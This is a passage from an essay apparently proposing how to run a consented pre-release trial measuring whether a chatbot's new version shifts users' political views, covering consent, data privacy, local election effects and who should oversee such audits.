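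The real loss is probably smaller. Orchinik and Rand showed their warning shortly before a single conversation in which the chatbot argued a case. In a long trial, people would read the consent form weeks earlier, and most of their conversations would be about something else. The candidate also isn't instructed to persuade, so a suspicious reader may have less to notice.

Researchers could measure the effect of disclosure by reminding a random half of participants about the study's purpose. The main trial would need about 42,000 people to detect a fall from 0.05 to 0.025 SD, which is too many. The reminders would be more practical to test in the short trial, because everyone in it discusses politics and the effects should be larger. If reminders made a clear difference there, researchers could choose a stricter margin for the main trial.

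### Consent and political privacy

The ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the trial by Velez and colleagues exempt from full review. Its platform alerted the researchers at once when a conversation seemed unsafe. A trial before release would be gentler in one respect, because nobody would instruct the chatbot to change anyone's mind. But it would be much larger and would involve a product that people already rely on.

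The trial should include only adults who have agreed to take part. Companies often test new versions on users without asking, which is hard to defend when the outcome being measured is someone's political values. The consent form should explain that the two versions may differ in how they discuss politics and that the researchers don't know whether this affects people.

If the trial finds that the candidate model moved people to the left, participants have a right to know, but telling them before the follow-up would make it hard to measure how long the effect lasts. An independent board could review the results halfway through and stop the trial if the shift was large, though the researchers would need to set a stricter threshold for that early review. All participants should receive a full debriefing after the last survey, with examples of how the two models' answers differed.

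The trial could also affect people outside it. If 8,150 people used a candidate model that shifted views by 0.05 SD, about 160 more would take one side of an evenly divided question. They would hardly matter if they were spread across a country, but they could change the result of a local election if they lived in one small district. Researchers should recruit from a wide area and avoid running the trial in the weeks before a vote.

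The records would also be sensitive because they would connect people's opinions on abortion or taxes with private conversations about their health and money. The six-month proposal would store only the topics of conversations by default, keep names separate from the logs and let people stop the logging at any time. The replay can't store only topics because it needs the original messages. Ruth's messages also contain details of her mother's illness, and her mother hasn't agreed to their use.

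One solution is for the company and the outside researchers to hold separate parts of the data. The company replays the conversations on its own systems and shares only scores, such as the number of replies that leaned one way. The researchers keep the survey answers and link them to the scores through random codes. The company then never learns how any participant votes, and the researchers never read the conversations. Participants should consent to the replay separately, so that they can refuse it and still join the trial. The company must also keep the survey answers out of its training data, its advertising and the chatbot's memory.

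### Who should run the trial

A company has to be involved because it controls the models, the accounts and the conversation records. But it also has a strong interest in the result, and could choose issues on which its model is balanced, set a generous margin or quietly drop a trial that was going badly.

Even careful academic researchers change their plans. Velez and colleagues list six departures from theirs. In one, they ran a check about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results, although they were supposed to run it before exporting any outcome data. The check used only conversation logs, so the delay probably made little difference, and readers can judge for themselves because the team reported it. If a company ran its own trial in private, outsiders might never hear of such changes.

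A government agency would be more independent of the company but might favour one side politically. A draft US federal contract clause would let the government test models for neutrality against its own benchmarks. A coalition led by the privacy organization EPIC warned that an administration could use the clause's undefined standards to push developers toward its own politics. An agency that chose the survey questions and decided which shifts were acceptable would have similar power.

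Dividing the work is probably safest. A regulator could require the trial and the publication of its results, without choosing the questions or the margin. A panel with members from different political parties could choose both before the audit began. University researchers could then run the surveys and analyse the data, with money from a common fund so that no single company paid them directly.

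The European Code already gives some protection to outside evaluators who test models after release. Companies may not retaliate against those who follow its rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Similar terms for a trial before release would let the public see an unwelcome result at about the same time as the model.
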